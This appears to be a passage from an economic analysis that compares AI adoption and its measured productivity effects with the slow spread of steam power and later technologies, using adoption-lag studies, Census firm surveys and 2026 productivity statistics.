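| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as industries growing more productive by clustering in towns. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards, so including them could make the peak higher but not earlier.

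The length of the delay depends on the starting point. In 2003, Crafts put the delay at about 80 years after Watt's engine, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak of steam's effect about a hundred years after Watt. The delay was around 150 years if counted from Newcomen. AI's starting point is also ambiguous, since ChatGPT is four years old but research on artificial neural networks goes back to the 1940s.

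### Shorter delays and uneven use

Steam spread slowly even for its time, but most technologies used to take decades. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner.

Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separately estimate how long a technology takes to reach a country (the adoption lag) and how much people use it once it has arrived. Suppose two countries install their first telephones in 1900, and one ends up with ten telephones per hundred people and the other with one. They have the same adoption lag, but the first uses telephones ten times as intensively. On a graph of use over time, a late start moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down.

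*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, applies this method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with data up to 2023 for the newest technologies. The last column gives the intensity of use in developing countries as a percentage of that in rich countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
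| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 years | 66% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Across all the technologies, those invented a century later had adoption lags about two-thirds shorter. Part of this decline comes from the method, which leaves out countries that haven't adopted a technology yet. Because the data end in 2023, a technology invented in 2009 can't show a lag of more than 14 years. Some recent inventions, such as solar power and electric cars, still spread slowly. Both required equipment that stayed expensive for decades.

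The internet reached countries quickly, but developing countries still use it less than half as intensively as rich ones. Fink and colleagues think mobile networks break this pattern and show poorer countries leaping ahead. However, their 4G data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, not how much they use it, so a farmer without a smartphone counts the same as someone who works online all day. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, gives better evidence of catching up. It finds that the gaps between countries have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

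### How many firms use AI, and how much

By the first of these measures, AI has spread very fast. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022. Surveys of firms show more modest adoption, and their results depend heavily on the question asked.

The US Census Bureau has the longest series on business use of AI. It surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only using AI to produce goods or services. It now covers any business function, so using AI to write an advertisement counts. The table takes Census figures from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It combines them with results from *Firm Data on AI*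 (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| American firms that used AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% in September 2023, about 10% in late 2025 |
| American firms that used AI in any business function | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 |
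| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% in October 2026 |
| The same, firms with 1–4 employees | 23.3% in October 2026 |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |
| Executives who regularly use AI themselves | more than two-thirds |

The two rows by firm size are averages of six surveys. Large firms use AI more, but that explains only part of the gap between 24.6% and 69%, because even among the largest American firms the rate is just 40.7% in the Census data. The rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. The next figures may be harder to compare, since the Census Bureau began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in its question on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order.

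Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage a year. Among American firms, that ratio for AI rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in less than 11 months. At the same pace, half of all firms would use AI by the end of 2028, and 80% by the autumn of 2031. This projection is based on a single year's growth and assumes that every firm will eventually find a use for AI. But even if adoption takes several years longer, AI will have spread much faster than steam did.

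The projection counts a firm that uses AI once every two weeks the same as one that has reorganized around it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread along an S-shaped curve when the measure includes how intensively each adopter uses them, so the number of adopters is a poor measure of total use.

AI use at work is still light. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the economic model for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues put the share of all work tasks that people do with AI at 1.4% in mid-2026. Steam engines made up 1.5% of British capital in 1830, though comparing a share of tasks with a share of capital gives only a rough sense of scale. AI reached this level less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while steam took 118 years from Newcomen's engine.

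Comparisons between countries often measure who builds AI rather than who uses it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* reports over $470 billion of private investment in American AI between 2013 and 2024, and about $50 billion in the European Union. But a German firm can use AI by renting an American model. If AI spreads as the internet did, poorer countries will get it almost as soon as rich ones but use it much less. Lower wages would be one reason, since they make an hour of saved work worth less.

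### What speeds adoption up and what doesn't

A mill owner who wanted steam power in 1800 had to pay about £56 per horsepower for an engine, find somewhere to put it and arrange deliveries of coal. Most office workers already have what they need to use AI. Someone else has to build the data centers, but the customer can subscribe and cancel if AI doesn't help, and falling prices are making it cheaper to try.

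People can also give AI instructions in ordinary language. Early computers required programmers, and early steam engines required mechanics to keep them running. An accountant can ask a model to compare two spreadsheets without learning a new skill, but still needs accounting knowledge to notice when the comparison is wrong.

Central updates may matter most over time. When Richard Trevithick built a better pumping engine, a mine that owned one of Watt's still had the old engine. Owners of steam-powered factories had to wait for old equipment to wear out before they electrified, but a firm that adopted AI in 2024 can use the latest model on the same laptops. An update can also change how the model behaves, so a bank that has tested one model for processing loans has to test the next one too.

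Fitting AI into an organization still takes work. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that steam required moving workers into factories and computers required firms to reshape their administration. He nevertheless expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, because computers raised productivity faster than steam. Crafts's figures support him on computers, which added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, compared with 0.38 for steam at its peak. But computers are only one case, which is weak evidence that AI will be faster than both.

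Easy installation doesn't reduce Frey's verification tax either, because firms remain responsible for what AI produces and still have to check it.

Regulation has had less effect on the number of adopters than one might expect. In Kent Applied's chart, the share of health care and social assistance businesses that use AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, which is above the average for all firms. But the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic counts as a user if it uses AI to schedule appointments or write to insurers but not to diagnose patients. Regulation is more likely to delay particular uses of AI than to delay a firm's first use of it.

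### Productivity in 2026

AI has not clearly raised growth in output per hour. In American business outside farming, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone. But the rate was 2.1% in the second quarter, which the bureau had first estimated at 1.4%.

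Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so AI does not explain the acceleration. In the latest year, the share of firms using AI rose from about 17% to 25%, but productivity grew no faster than its average since 2019.

People don't yet use AI enough for it to have had much effect on productivity. Suppose they do 1.4% of work tasks with AI and get 35% more done on those tasks, the gain that Korinek and colleagues assume in their modest scenario. Output per hour would then be about 0.5% higher than without AI, which averages 0.13 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives do on average, the gain would be 1.3%, or 0.35 points a year. Nobody could reliably detect either effect in growth figures that move from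 2.1% to 3.6% from one quarter to the next.

Firms' survey answers are consistent with this arithmetic. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a little under half a percentage point a year. In a Census supplement last winter, Tabarrok notes, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their number of employees, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

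### Delay, small effects or poor measurement

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The White House lists three explanations from economists, each of which could also apply to AI: the benefits took time to arrive, the statistics missed them, or computers didn't raise productivity.

Poor measurement is the weakest explanation for AI's small measured effect so far. Official figures do miss some benefits, such as free help with homework or better advice at the same price. But executives can look at their own costs and sales, and most see no effect either, though they might overlook a gain of 1%. The history of computers also suggests that the problem is limited. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, and Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to the 0.68 that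 computers contributed to annual growth. An error of that size could hide much of AI's present effect, but not explosive growth.

Delay fits the evidence best, since most firms either don't use AI or use it for a small part of their work, but large gains may not follow. The White House cites forecasts of how much AI will raise American GDP after ten years, from Daron Acemoglu's 0.9–1.6% to 20–45% by economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Even a 45% gain would average less than 4% a year, and both forecasts are compatible with a barely visible effect in 2026.

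Building a data center adds to GDP that year, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. The White House confuses building AI with benefiting from it when it argues that the lowest forecasts already look wrong because AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annualized rate in the first half of 2025.

To tell whether AI's effects are delayed or small, researchers would need to know how many hours each firm's staff use AI and for which tasks, then follow the firm's output per hour for several years. If the effects are delayed, firms that started in 2024 should pull ahead of similar firms that started in 2026, even when both use AI equally often. If the effects are small, heavy users will gain little more than light users, however long they have had AI. Crafts could make his estimates for steam because British factory returns recorded horsepower from 1838, whereas the main Census question on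 AI records only whether a firm used it at all.

To test for poor measurement, researchers need counts that don't depend on prices, such as the number of insurance claims a firm settles correctly or patients a clinic treats successfully. If these counts per worker rose much faster than official output per worker in the same industries, the statistics would be missing real gains.
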